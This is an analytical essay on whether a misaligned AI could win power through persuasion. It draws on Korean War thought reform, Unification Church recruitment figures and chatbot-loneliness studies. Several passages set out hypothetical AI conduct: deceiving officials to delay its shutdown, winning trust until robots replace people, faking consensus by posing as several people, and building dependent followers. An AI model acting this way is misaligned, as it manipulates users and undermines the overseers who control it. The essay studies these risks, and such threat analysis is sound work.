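On the other hand, an AI assistant doesn't have to win people's attention, because they already open it for help. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Tadepalli also leaves out indirect methods, such as an AI controlling what a social media platform recommends.

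But people who ask an AI for help with one thing haven't agreed to listen to it about everything. A user who asks for a recipe and gets a speech against shutting down AI will probably close the window. A misaligned assistant would have to keep to the subjects its users raised and wait for a useful one. This would severely limit a public campaign, but it would hardly hinder an AI that a minister consulted every morning about what to do.

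### Quicker routes to power

Suppose an AI could overcome all these obstacles and guide a whole society for years without anyone stopping it. It would probably also be very good at hacking, scientific research and designing robots, so it could take control sooner and rely less on people.

AI might develop technical ability before it develops the ability to influence people lastingly, and then it would never need to depend on a long political campaign. Developers can train an AI on mathematics and programming by checking its answers automatically, but they have no such quick test for lasting influence. However, in a 2023 post that Tadepalli quotes, Sam Altman predicted the opposite, expecting superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. The results of Hackenburg and colleagues support his prediction for text conversations, but they don't show that AI can lead a movement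 or manage a coalition.

Influence could also be the first stage of a quicker plan. An AI that still needed people to run power stations and chip factories might convince them it was safe, so that they would build the robots to replace themselves. It would need their trust only until the robots were ready. People would be no safer if an AI skipped the political campaign because it could already use force.

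### A view in between

The sceptics may be right about single conversations but not about long relationships. On this view, neither people nor machines can yet persuade a chosen individual of whatever they like, so a misaligned AI could not rely on doing it. An AI companion that someone talks to every day for months might be more dangerous, because the person could come to depend on it and withdraw from friends who would have disagreed with it. Researchers know little about whether family and friends can help people who become dependent in this way.

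This view is consistent with the arguments about vigilance and attention, because those apply mainly to strangers, whereas people trust a companion and choose to spend time with it. But someone can depend on a companion for comfort and still ignore its political opinions, so dependency alone doesn't establish that the AI could direct the person's actions. For important decisions, a sensible precaution would be to involve several people and ask someone, or another AI, to argue the opposite case.

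### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the dispute depends on six factual questions:

1. Does pressure produce lasting conversion, or do people go back to their old beliefs once it stops?
2. How many people can a group recruit, and how many of them stay? A movement that loses members as fast as it gains them won't protect an AI for long.
3. Can an AI isolate people, make them dependent and lead them into gradually larger commitments? Human groups have often done this by controlling where members live and whom they meet, which a chatbot can't do directly.
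4. Do the results of persuasion experiments carry over to ordinary life, where people can ignore the AI, ask a friend or change their minds again next week?
5. Whose compliance would the AI need? Deceiving three officials and winning over a third of the electorate are very different tasks.
6. Would anyone notice in time, and still have the power to do something about it?

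## What thought reform achieved in prisons and camps

Can intense pressure change what captives believe, or only what they say and do while the pressure lasts? In the early 1950s, the Chinese Communists tried to change the beliefs of their own population, Western civilians in their prisons, and United Nations soldiers in camps in North Korea. During the Korean War, the American side tried to turn captured Chinese soldiers against Communism, and at first sight it was far more successful.

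The American journalist Edward Hunter, author of *Brainwashing in Red China* (1951), introduced the word "brainwashing" as a translation of *hsi nao* ("wash brain"), which he had heard from Chinese informants. The programme's official name meant something closer to "ideological remolding". In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton (1961) complained that people had come to imagine brainwashing as an irresistible, almost magical way of controlling minds. He mentions an American visitor to Moscow who thought the Russians were "brainwashing" pregnant women to prepare them for natural childbirth.

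In his 1960 survey *Brainwashing*, the psychologist Edgar Schein found little sign that the Chinese had based their methods on Pavlov's experiments on dogs, as others had assumed. He traced the methods to the Communist Party's early years, when it needed recruits and was too weak to impose itself by force. It treated captured enemy soldiers leniently, told them they had only been misguided, and won many genuine converts among them. The AI in *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* is in a similar position, because it needs supporters until it can safely do without them.

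### Whom the researchers studied

Over 17 months in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955, Lifton interviewed 40 people who had been through thought reform. The 25 Westerners, 13 of them missionaries, had just come out of Chinese prisons. Newspapers announced their arrival, and Lifton approached them through people they trusted, often within days. He typically spent 15 to 20 hours with each, and visited many of them again three or four years later. The 15 Chinese had gone through thought reform in universities or special "revolutionary colleges" and then left the country, often because they had reacted badly to it. People the programme had thoroughly won over would probably have stayed in China, so this group likely included few of them.

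In 1953 Schein, then an army psychologist, interviewed American soldiers on their release from the Korean camps. For *Coercive Persuasion* (1961), Schein, Schneier and Barker interviewed 15 American civilians three to five years after their imprisonment. They looked for people who had experienced the full force of thought reform and had either given way or held out, rather than a typical group. Both studies are good evidence of how thought reform worked, but neither sample can show what percentage of prisoners it converted.

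### What happened in the cells

The most thorough thought reform took place in a prison in Peking. According to Schein, the authorities usually didn't tell a new prisoner what he had done. They treated his guilt as obvious to everybody except him, and his first task was to discover his crime. They stopped his mail and allowed him only Communist newspapers. He slept little because interrogations might come at any hour, and he might have to stand or squat for long periods or wear chains.

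Most of the pressure came from his cellmates. The authorities put him with several Chinese prisoners who were further along in their own reform, and the whole cell could advance only if he did. His cellmates argued with him, insulted him and sometimes hit him, day and night, for weeks or months. If his hands were chained behind his back, he also depended on them to feed him and help him use the toilet. They believed he was guilty and saw his denials as stubbornness.

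Prisoners soon confessed. Charles Vincent, a French doctor, invented a story of espionage after two days. Francis Luca, an Italian priest who had resolved to say nothing false, held out for about two weeks before he too invented a confession. The interrogators rejected these inventions because they wanted a confession that the prisoner himself could believe.

Then a prisoner's treatment suddenly improved, often when he was close to collapse. On Christmas Day, judges in a sunlit room offered one priest cigarettes and tea. They sympathised with him about the conditions and asked only that he make a really good confession. Lifton thinks this kindness led prisoners to cooperate in their own reform, because they now had something to hope for and somebody to please.

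With his cellmates' help, the prisoner learned to describe real events from "the people's standpoint". In these descriptions, a letter about a trip through farmland became economic intelligence for the Americans, and chatting with embassy staff became aid to the enemy. He also had to denounce friends and colleagues, which made it harder to return to his old loyalties. In daily study sessions, the group applied Communist doctrine to each member's life. An instructor asked one priest, who had a servant to make his bed, whether he believed in serving others, and then who made his bed in the morning.

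A prisoner who made progress got better conditions, and people became friendly to him after months of hostility. He rewrote his confession until it satisfied the authorities. Father Luca's final version was two short paragraphs long. The authorities then usually sentenced the prisoner to about as much time as he had already served and expelled him from China.

Schein divides this process into three stages. *Unfreezing* wears down the prisoner's health, relationships and confidence until he is ready for a way out. *Changing* begins when he identifies with somebody who seems to have found one, usually a cellmate, and tries out that person's worldview. In *refreezing*, the new beliefs become stable because they fit with the prisoner's other values and the people around him share them. Western prisoners had to go through much of this last stage after their release, in countries where hardly anybody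 shared their new beliefs.

Lifton also described eight themes that mark an environment of this kind:

1. *Milieu control*: the group controls what people read, hear and say to one another.
2. *Mystical manipulation*: leaders arrange events so that they seem spontaneous and part of a higher purpose.
3. *The demand for purity*: the world divides into good and evil, and everyone falls short.
4. *The cult of confession*: people must keep revealing their faults to the group.
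5. *The sacred science*: the doctrine is both holy and scientifically proven, so nobody may question it.
6. *Loading the language*: stock phrases replace thought.
7. *Doctrine over person*: when someone's experience contradicts the doctrine, the experience must be wrong.
8. *The dispensing of existence*: the group decides who has a right to exist.

Lifton meant these eight criteria for judging any group, and people on both sides of the later dispute about cults used them. They describe the kind of pressure a group applies, so a group could meet all eight without keeping many of its members.

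### How the prison camps differed

The Chinese held thousands of soldiers, too many for this treatment, and wanted propaganda from them more than conversion. In the prisons they had surrounded each man with a united group, but in the camps they broke groups up by separating officers from their men and removing anyone who emerged as a leader. They also banned religious services and any other activity they hadn't organised, and planted so many informers that nobody could be sure he could trust his friends.

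The captors also made collaboration look more common than it was. An interrogator might show a prisoner military information in a friend's handwriting. The friend might only have agreed to copy it from a manual the Chinese already had, but the prisoner didn't know that and saw less reason to hold out himself.

Demands usually started small. Schein, quoted in *The Code of Conduct* (Wolters, 1971), explains that the Chinese always required some participation, however trivial, and repeated their demands endlessly. Most prisoners had to sign a long list of camp rules shortly after they arrived. Months later, a man who had spat in the wrong place might have to confess and criticise himself in front of his company. Prisoners who wrote a short autobiography were asked for a longer one, then accused of lying wherever the two disagreed. Letters home went out if they included a line about peace. Psychologists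 later tested in the laboratory whether small steps like these make larger ones easier.

Prisoners who cooperated got fresh fruit, cigarettes, more freedom of movement and a peace dove to wear on the lapel. They also got company, which mattered to men who no longer trusted one another. Refusal could mean less food, hard labour or a mock execution.

### What the American soldiers did

*POW The Fight Continues After the Battle* (1955), the report of the official American inquiry by the Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War, states that the enemy captured 7,190 Americans in the Korean War. Of these, 2,730 died in the camps and 4,428 came home. Investigators questioned the conduct of 565 survivors, then cleared 373 or dropped their cases. That left at most 192 who could be charged with serious offences, or about one in 23 of those who came home. By July 1955 courts-martial had convicted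 six of them, and 112 cases were still open. Korean War Educator's *Missing in Action/Prisoners of War* gives a later, slightly lower count of 4,418 returned.

Another 21 Americans refused to come home, but the committee thought that few of them were sincere Communists. Some had informed on fellow prisoners and had good reason to stay away. Most of the 21 eventually left China.

Minor cooperation was much more common. Nearly every prisoner told interrogators more than his name, rank, number and date of birth, and many signed or wrote something useful to the enemy. Of 78 men the Chinese pressed to confess to germ warfare, 38 signed confessions. Schein reports estimates that between 10 and 70 per cent of prisoners collaborated at least once, depending on the definition. He considers these figures nearly meaningless, partly because the men often couldn't tell what would count as collaboration.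 The evidence therefore doesn't establish that most prisoners collaborated.

Hardly any prisoners changed their beliefs. The committee called the share of sincere converts "infinitesimal", and Schein found virtually no ideological conversion. Most prisoners withdrew into themselves, cooperated enough to survive, and tried to avoid helping the propaganda. Schein thinks they made many of their mistakes because they could no longer talk decisions over with somebody they trusted. So isolation made the men easier to use, but it also left them apathetic.

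Wolters summarises Julius Segal's study of 3,323 returning soldiers. Segal classed 15 per cent as "participators", whose conduct had led to a recommendation for court-martial or dishonourable discharge, and 5 per cent as resisters. The other 80 per cent fell in between. Participators and resisters hardly differed in age, education, religion or rank, but promises of reward influenced 92 per cent of the participators and only 10 per cent of the resisters. More than three-quarters of the participators had suffered few threats and little or no physical abuse.

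The Chinese rewarded men who cooperated and punished men who refused, so these differences partly result from how each man behaved and don't show that abuse is ineffective. Prisoners also didn't have to be beaten to know what might happen to them if they refused. According to Schein, more than 40 per cent of the prisoners had died within the first six months, and the survivors remembered it.

### What became of the civilian converts

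Several hundred Western civilians were imprisoned in China, but Schein estimates that perhaps no more than 50 received full thought reform. The others received a careless version, were kept in solitary confinement, or shared cells with prisoners who were as hostile to Communism as they were. The low number of converts is therefore weaker evidence of resistance than it seems.

Even the full treatment produced confessions much more reliably than conversions. All of the 25 Westerners Lifton studied made incriminating confessions. But Schein calls it "a rare outcome" for a freed prisoner to defend Communism and repeat his confession. In his view, this happened only if the prisoner was already inclined to change and was also put in a well-run group cell. Some prisoners retracted their confessions as soon as the Communists released them.

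The Americans who seemed converted when they reached Hong Kong later fell into three groups. Some soon wondered how they could ever have believed what they had said. Others wavered between the two sides for years. A third group still believed that they had been guilty and that China had treated them leniently, and they tried to live by the principles they had learned even when other Americans were hostile. Schein counts "several" people in each group, which is too many to dismiss out of 50 or so.

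Lifton's follow-up visits suggest similarly mixed results. Dr Vincent left prison sympathetic to Communism, but in Hong Kong he trusted neither side and missed the order of prison life. Father Simon, a Jesuit, was still defending his captors years later, though he had to suppress some doubts to do it. Another priest, Father Benet, had moved from apparent convert to apparent resister.

People's own accounts of their resistance weren't reliable either. Bishop Barker's story of outwitting his captors at every turn had grown more heroic than what had happened. A researcher who only asked former prisoners what thought reform had done to them could therefore have underestimated its effects on some and overestimated them on others.

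### The Chinese prisoners who refused to go home

About one in 200 of the surviving American prisoners chose to stay with the other side, compared with two out of three Chinese prisoners held by UN forces. In *The Hijacked War*, the historian David Cheng Chang counts 7,110 Chinese prisoners who returned to China and 14,342 who went to Taiwan, then ruled by the Nationalists, whom the Communists had defeated. Only two of the men who went to Taiwan were from there. If these men had changed their beliefs in captivity, they would be the war's largest example of successful thought reform.

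A popular explanation, which Chang finds inadequate, is that they had nothing to change. The Communists captured many Nationalist soldiers during the Chinese civil war and took them into their own army, and such men might be expected to desert as soon as they could. But prisoners with similar service records made different choices. Chang argues in an earlier study, *To Return Home or "Return to Taiwan"* (2011), that the prisoners' wider experience did matter. Zhao Huilin, whom Chang interviewed in Taiwan, was 13 when local Communists persecuted his family, and a man could have a grievance like that whichever army he had served in.

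Violence in the camps better explains the size of the majority. American, Chinese Communist and Nationalist intelligence independently estimated that about 3,000 committed anti-Communists controlled the other prisoners. They managed this even though the camps also held more than 7,000 members of the Communist Party and its youth league. In April 1952 UN officials interviewed some 19,000 prisoners about whether they would go home, and more than 14,000 said they would violently resist being sent back. On the eve of these interviews, someone murdered a former student who supported the Communists.

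The anti-Communists also forced other prisoners to join in their activities. After a few such acts, a prisoner had to fear punishment if he returned to China, even if his opinions had not changed. Many Communists and neutral prisoners went along with the dominant group for this reason and did not have to be converted.

If the intelligence estimate is right, roughly one in five of the men who went to Taiwan was a committed anti-Communist. Some of the others may have quietly preferred Taiwan too, and spies could hardly have told them apart from men who were afraid.

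The Americans had also set up an indoctrination programme, which they extended to the Chinese prisoners in the spring of 1951. Chang calls it "brainwashing, American style" and thinks it was very effective at producing declared anti-Communists. But it also helped the committed minority take over the camps, so it is impossible to tell how many prisoners were persuaded by the lessons and how many gave in to that minority.

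About 440 prisoners who had first refused to return to China changed their minds in the final months, when a commission led by India had custody of them. That is only about 3 per cent, which is some evidence that the others were sincere, but they still had reason to fear returning. The men who went to Taiwan then lived under a government that celebrated them as heroes and used their choice to argue that it was the rightful ruler of China. The pressure on them to be anti-Communist never went away, so nobody can tell whether their beliefs would have outlasted it.

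Prior politics probably explains who led the anti-Communists, and violence and fear explain much of how they got the majority to follow them. Indoctrination may also have contributed, but nobody can measure how much.

### How much of this applies to AI

Thought reform in prisons and camps often produced compliance but rarely produced conversion that outlasted captivity. How far this applies to AI depends partly on whether captivity explains these results and whether a more skilful persuader would have done better.

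The propaganda in the Korean camps was often terrible. One lecturer told American soldiers that very few people in the United States owned a car. Factory workers who had already heard Communist arguments at home found them easy to dismiss. Current AI would not make the lecturer's mistake about car ownership, and the failure of these lectures is weak evidence of how a persuader that knows its audience well would do.

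The people who converted also tended to go home to places where others disagreed with their new beliefs. By contrast, the soldiers whom the Chinese Communists won over during the civil war had joined the Red Army and lived among people who shared their new beliefs. An AI assistant could similarly support a belief it had encouraged for years. It would then matter less whether the belief could survive without that support, provided the person kept using the assistant.

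China's wider population is a useful comparison because most of these people were not in prison. Study groups of 10 to 12 people met in villages, schools and factories across the country, and every member had to end up supporting the official view. Visitors saw extraordinary conformity. But when Mao invited criticism in the Hundred Flowers campaign, people voiced a great deal of it, and defectors said that many people had conformed without conviction. Schein judges that the effects were uneven, but strong among idealistic young people. So even outside prison, more people complied than believed, and the state could still punish anyone who refused to take part.

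A chatbot cannot withhold someone's food, chain their hands or stop their mail. It also cannot surround them with cellmates, who seem to have been essential to the few real conversions. Schein argues that people can dismiss one or two others who disagree with them, but find it very hard to hold out when three or more seem to have reached the same view independently. An AI could imitate this kind of agreement online by posing as several unconnected people, but they would be a poor substitute for cellmates because the person could leave or ignore them.

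An AI would therefore probably convert fewer people than Chinese thought reform did, and get less compliance. This is reassuring if the AI needs a mass movement, but much less so if it needs only one person to delay a shutdown.

The Korean War shows how much can depend on brief compliance. In the April 1952 interviews, thousands of prisoners said they did not want to go home, though many may not have meant it. President Truman had already decided not to force any prisoner to return, so the Americans had far too few men to offer China. In Chang's account, the dispute prolonged the war by 15 months. Some prisoners later changed their minds, too late to undo the delay.

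Even a low rate of serious cooperation could be dangerous if an AI needed only one of several people to cooperate. Suppose one person in 23 would, the upper limit for serious offences among the American prisoners, and each of 25 employees could give the AI what it wanted. If their decisions were independent, the chance that at least one would cooperate is about 67 per cent. The true rate should be much lower among people who are well fed and free to leave. The other employees could also raise the alarm the same day. One American officer's conduct in the camps was so blatant that 180 fellow prisoners accused him of collaborating, but no American authority could act on it until they got home.

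## How many people cults recruited and kept

Most people cults tried to recruit could walk away, as a chatbot's users can, so they are a closer comparison than prisoners. Researchers know most about recruitment to the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in South Korea in 1954. Its followers, popularly called Moonies, believed that Moon was the Messiah. Young Western converts gave up university or a career to sell flowers and look for recruits on the street, and many married a stranger Moon had picked for them. From the mid-1970s, worried parents heard that the church had brainwashed their children. Some paid *deprogrammers* to kidnap the converts and lock them up until they renounced the church.

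### Barker's study of the Unification Church

The sociologist Eileen Barker set out to test whether the church had a technique that people could not resist. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) recalls that a church member suggested the study. He was worried that another sociologist was about to give a paper on the church based only on the media and one disaffected former member. Barker replied that researchers had little alternative while the church kept them out, and he asked whether she would study it herself.

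Barker and the Unification Church took about two years to agree terms. She insisted on independent funding and on a complete list of British members, from which she could choose interviewees at random. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time, and gave questionnaires to members and to people outside the church. Field's *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church* lists samples of 224 British members, 217 people who had attended workshops and 1,621 who had applied to attend one.

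Barker could not learn from interviews with members how often recruitment failed, so she tracked more than 1,000 people who agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. Barker writes in *In God's Name* that the church had almost complete control over these weekend seminars, which were cut off from the outside world. Guests had little chance to talk without a member present, and someone was likely to accompany them even to the bathroom. Members also complimented guests profusely. The Spectator's review of Barker's book (1984) mentions that someone in Liverpool told her she had a beautiful nose.

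Ninety per cent of the guests did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years, so this environment alone did not determine what people did. Barker later found that a large majority of the first members' children, who had grown up in the church, had left as well.

Other writers give more detailed figures, which don't quite agree. According to The Spectator, 10 per cent of guests joined for more than a week and 4 per cent were full-time members two years later. *Notes on Brainwashing & ‘Cults’*, an online compilation of research, quotes one summary of Barker's results that gives 8 per cent and under 4 per cent. It also quotes a summary in which under 25 per cent stayed more than a week and 5 per cent were full-time members after a year. The figures differ mainly for the first few weeks. If one guest in ten joined and most of those left within two years, fewer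 than 5 per cent remained, which fits all three versions.

Workshop guests were already unusually interested in the church. Many more people visited one of its centres and went no further. Barker estimated that at least 999 in every 1,000 people who visited a centre in 1979 had resisted the church's persuasion by the mid-1980s.

The American psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed 104 potential converts in the United States at about the same time, and Barker describes his results as remarkably similar to her own. The two researchers came from different disciplines and countries, but both were studying the same church.

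The church also looked much bigger than it was. When Barker said on the radio that it had fewer than 150 members in Britain, listeners called in to say they knew of hundreds. Students in British Columbia told her that there were hundreds of members there too, but she searched for two days and found that there were only four. In *The Unification Church*, Barker (2018) explains that members spent long hours in public places, and that people counted converts more readily than those who had left. The church wanted to seem successful and its opponents wanted it to seem dangerous, so neither had much reason to correct the figures. A politician could likewise overestimate the strength of an AI's following if they had to judge it from what was visible.

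### Who joined, and why

Barker compared joiners with workshop guests who had not joined, and both groups with people of similar age and background who had no connection to the church. The joiners tended to be white, middle-class young people who wanted to improve the world and were often looking for a religious answer to its problems. They were not especially weak or suggestible. A few members had joined without attending a workshop, after reading the church's scripture on their own.

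Galanter and colleagues found more signs of distress. For *The "Moonies"* (1979), they gave a 216-item questionnaire to a representative sample of 237 members. The members scored lower on general well-being than other people of their age and sex, and reported that they had been considerably more distressed before they converted. This suggests that the church attracted unhappy people and made them feel somewhat better. But converts may remember their old lives as worse than they were, because they have learned to believe that the church rescued them.

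The most influential account of conversion came from the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark, who studied Moon's early American followers. In 1965 they proposed seven conditions, all of which a person had to meet to become a fully committed member:

1. The person feels serious and lasting tension.
2. They tend to look for religious solutions to problems.
3. They come to see themselves as a religious seeker.
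4. They meet the group at a turning point in their life.
5. They form an emotional bond with at least one member.
6. Their ties to people outside the group are weak, or they break them.
7. They spend a lot of time with other members.

Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, tested this account on Nichiren Shoshu, an American Buddhist movement. They drew on Snow's year and a half as a participant and on 504 testimonies from the movement's newspaper. The testimonies seemed to fit the first condition, but the converts' troubles explain little without a comparison group. Some 69 per cent of the converts described an earlier spiritual problem, such as a lack of purpose, and the average convert mentioned about three problems of any kind. Such troubles were also common outside the movement. A national survey in 1957 found that 75 per cent of American parents had trouble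 raising their children and that about 41 per cent of adults had problems in their marriages.

Snow and Phillips concluded that only emotional bonds and intensive contact with members were essential to conversion. But they had no equally detailed record of people who met the movement and didn't join, which weakens their test. Even if every convert had a friend in the group, many people with such a friend might never have joined.

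Other research also points to the importance of friendship. *Networks and Religion Ties That Bind* (2014) quotes a 1980 study in which Stark and William Bainbridge concluded that ordinary members, rather than missionaries, are the main recruiters for the Mormon church, because they make friends with outsiders and draw them into a network of believers. The church instructed members to avoid or play down religion while forming these friendships, and to mention only later that they were Mormons. Snow and two other colleagues found that successful movements of many kinds, including non-religious ones, recruit mainly through friends and family.

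An AI could message strangers with far less effort than a missionary needs to knock on doors, but these findings suggest that contacting strangers is a poor way to win converts. The AI would have to befriend people itself or work through followers who already had friends. Lewis also warns in *Sects & Stats* that the kind of people who join new religions had changed substantially by the twenty-first century, so the idealistic students of the 1970s may be a poor guide to who would be susceptible now.

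### What the numbers mean

Barker and the sociologist James Richardson thought these rates refuted the popular idea of brainwashing. *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'* quotes Richardson's account of a court brief, which included the question of why so many members left and the groups stayed so small if the technique was so powerful. The Unification Church and the Hare Krishna movement each had at most two or three thousand members in the United States. The Family, formerly the Children of God, had recruited more than 57,000 people in about 25 years and had about 3,000 adult members left.

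Michael Langone, a psychologist who worked with former members and their families, saw the same low percentage as evidence of great power. Two years after a short workshop, nearly 4 per cent of the guests were still members and had given up their ordinary lives for the church. By comparison, about 1 per cent of the audience at the preacher Billy Graham's rallies came forward, and they then went home to their families and jobs. Defenders of the brainwashing theory also pointed out that no serious expert had claimed brainwashing worked on everyone.

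The comparison with Graham is misleading because someone who had agreed to spend a weekend at a workshop was already more interested than most people in a stadium. Visitors to the church's centres are a somewhat fairer comparison, and fewer than one in 200 of them were in the movement two years later. But Langone was right that the few who stayed gave up a great deal. Schein counted only "several" lasting converts among perhaps 50 people who went through full thought reform in Chinese prisons. It is striking that a weekend of lectures and flattery came at all close to that percentage, even given that the guests, unlike the prisoners, had volunteered.

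According to the court brief, Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist who treated former members, argued that cults had replaced physical force with affection, and that affection worked better. The numbers don't support this as a general rule, since most guests who received the affection went home. It could still be true of people who already wanted a new community.

Randomly turning away some willing guests and counting how many joined anyway would have settled how much the workshops added, but nobody ran that experiment. Barker's results rule out a technique that works on nearly everybody, but they are compatible with one that strongly influences a small minority or one that mostly identifies people who were ready to join.

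Recruitment rates also don't measure how much control a group has over the people who stay, and a movement that fails to attract almost everyone it approaches can still lead its members to do terrible things. In 1978 more than 900 followers of Jim Jones died in a mass murder and suicide at Jonestown, in Guyana. *Religious Movements* (Barker, 1986) notes that the community had rehearsed the suicide several times, although some people were shot as they tried to escape.

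### What the psychologists' association decided

In the 1980s the American Psychological Association set up a task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion. Singer chaired it and Langone was a member. The task force argued in its report that cults and some commercial training programmes used such methods to do serious harm. In May 1987 the association's board responsible for social and ethical questions declined to accept the report because it lacked scientific rigour and was not even-handed enough.

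The board found the report inadequate but said it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue. People who reject the idea of brainwashing often cite this decision as the profession's verdict, but the board did not conclude that cults never manipulate people or that their members come to no harm. Many sociologists were willing to go further. The American Sociological Association and the Society for the Scientific Study of Religion both agreed to sign a court brief against the brainwashing theory.

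### Why former members gave such different accounts

Psychologists and sociologists had often listened to different people. Barker notes that supporters of the brainwashing theory relied mainly on former members, especially those who had been deprogrammed. Deprogrammed members condemned their old groups more strongly than those who had left on their own. Deprogrammers told them they had been brainwashed, and the treatment counted as successful only if they accepted this.

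Langone (2005) acknowledges the problem and compares two surveys that illustrate it. Both found former members through chains of personal contacts. In the earlier one, by Conway, Siegelman and Coggins, about 70 per cent of 426 people had been through deprogramming, and 44 per cent came from the Unification Church. In Langone's own survey of about 300 people from 101 groups, only 13 per cent had been through deprogramming, and 60 per cent had left without outside help. Someone who knew only the first survey could easily conclude that members hardly ever leave without outside help. Neither survey can measure what share of members leave, because everyone surveyed had already left.

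Langone also thinks that parents formed their picture of cults from an unusually effective programme in Boonville, California. The New York Review of Books describes a recruit called Chris who joined "the Family" there after a dinner invitation. Six weeks later he was a full-time member. The group told only those who had proved sincere and obedient about Moon's role as the Messiah. Galanter estimated from conversations with members that Moon's church recruited about half of its new American members by deception in the peak years of the early 1970s.

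Barker's London figures may therefore be too low for a programme that hides its purpose. In *Brainwashing and the Moonies* (1984), the anthropologist Galanti describes attending a three-day workshop in California under a false identity. She saw none of the brainwashing techniques she had expected, but was struck by how strongly the members' subtle social pressure affected her.

### How large could a movement become?

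A group that recruits steadily doesn't grow for ever if its members keep leaving. It grows until the number leaving each year equals the number joining:

*steady membership = people joining each year ÷ share of members leaving each year*

Suppose that 1,000 people attend workshops each year, 80 of them join, and half of each year's recruits leave within two years. If members leave at a constant rate, about 71 per cent stay each year (0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5) and 29 per cent leave. Membership would reach about 137 after two years and 265 after ten, then level off at roughly 270 (80 ÷ 0.29). After 30 years, 2,400 people would have joined and more than 2,100 of them would have left.

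This is close to what Barker saw in Britain, where the church had a few hundred members at most. The Family shows the same pattern. If it recruited evenly over 25 years, about 2,300 people joined each year, so with 3,000 members, the average recruit stayed little more than a year.

Now suppose that an AI reaches a thousand times as many people. The result depends heavily on whether the same share of them join:

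| Guests or contacts a year | Share who join | Share of members who leave each year | Steady membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8% | 29% | 270 |
| 1,000,000 | 8% | 29% | 270,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 8% | 15% | 550,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 29% | 3,400 |

If the rates stayed the same, the AI would have about 270,000 members, or roughly one person in 200 in a country the size of Britain in 1979. They would be a formidable political force if they were as devoted as Moon's followers, who worked full-time for the church. That is still far below the 25 to 30 per cent of the public that *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* describes as easy to win over. Halving the rate at which members leave would double the total, as would doubling the number of people the AI contacts.

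The last row gives the most realistic reason not to simply multiply Barker's figures. Her guests had met a member, heard something about the group and agreed to give up a weekend, whereas most people who open a chatbot want help with something else. The most receptive people may also respond first, so the share who join would fall as the AI reached more people. Most people also seem to be recruited through friendships, and an organisation with a thousand times as many contacts doesn't necessarily have a thousand times as many friendships.

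Other differences favour the AI. A workshop lasted a weekend, but people may talk to a chatbot every day for years. The chatbot could provide the emotional bond and intensive contact that Snow and Phillips considered essential. Like the recruits at Boonville, users who don't know anyone is trying to recruit them have less reason to be on their guard. The 8 per cent figure could therefore be too low for some users, even if it is far too high for the average one.

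The calculation would also change if members recruited their own friends. Membership would then grow by a percentage each year instead of levelling off, as long as recruits outnumbered the people leaving. If 29 per cent left each year, every 100 members would have to bring in at least 30 people a year for the movement to grow. If they brought in 40, it would grow by 11 per cent a year and double in under seven years. *Notes on Brainwashing & ‘Cults’* observes that cults would have taken over the world long ago if they could recruit like this without losing members.

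All these figures are for people who reorganised their lives around a group. An AI might need only a vote or a signature from most of its supporters, and many more people would give that. But high turnover would be a bigger problem for the AI than for a small sect. In the example with 270,000 members, 80,000 people would leave every year, and any of them could tell a journalist what the AI had asked them to do.

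## Isolation and dependency

Most people who joined the Unification Church left within two years, and a group that wants to keep its members longer has to give them reasons to stay. It can isolate them from people and sources that would contradict it, or make them dependent on it for something they cannot easily get elsewhere, such as affection, income or judgment. A misaligned AI would need some form of isolation or dependency for its influence to outlast a conversation, because its users can close the program at any time.

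### What one dissenter can do

In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines matched a fourth in length. People who answered alone were wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. Asch seated each student in the experiment with a group of secret accomplices, who all gave the same wrong answer aloud on 12 of the 18 rounds. The students went along with about 37 per cent of these answers, though roughly a quarter of the students never did. A single accomplice had hardly any effect, but three had nearly as much as a larger group, which fits Schein's remark about how hard it is to hold out against three cellmates.

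Asch then told one accomplice to answer correctly, and the students' errors fell to about a quarter of what they had been. Even when the accomplice gave an answer that was worse than the majority's, the students made errors only 9 per cent of the time. When he answered correctly for a while and then joined the majority, their errors rose back to the original level.

Asch's students conformed much less when they could write down their answers privately, so most of those who conformed aloud probably weren't convinced. A chatbot's user usually has no audience, so an AI would get little help from embarrassment. But Asch's students could see the lines for themselves. Someone judging whether a colleague is disloyal, or whether an AI is safe to keep running, has no such clear evidence and must rely much more on what other people say.

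Controlling groups deliberately remove dissenters. The Chinese authorities put an unreformed prisoner in a cell where everyone else agreed, and Jim Jones moved his followers from California to a settlement in the jungle of Guyana. Cutting outside ties also makes leaving harder, because the relatives who would have argued with a member are often the ones who would have given them somewhere to stay. But isolation may matter more for keeping members than for recruiting them, since the converts Snow and Phillips studied didn't need weak ties to outsiders to convert.

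### Do chatbots cut people off from others?

People who use chatbots heavily tend to be lonelier than people who don't. Chatbots may be isolating them, or lonely people may be turning to chatbots for company. Suppose that 100 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely, and that 30 per cent of the lonely people use a chatbot heavily, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. Then 30 of the 120 heavy users are lonely (25 per cent), compared with 70 of the other 880 people (8 per cent). Heavy users would be about three times as likely to be lonely even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

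Random assignment can separate these explanations, but only for the factors that researchers assign. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The team, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person a format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or their own choice). An early version of the results reported several differences between these groups. For example, after controlling for time spent, people who used a voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed.

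In a revised summary, Fang and colleagues reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions, but people who chose to use the chatbot more still fared worse. In the early version, these people ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. Because nobody assigned them to use it more, this result, like a survey's, can't show that heavier use caused these outcomes. Someone whose relationship broke down in the second week, for example, might both talk to ChatGPT more and feel lonelier. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

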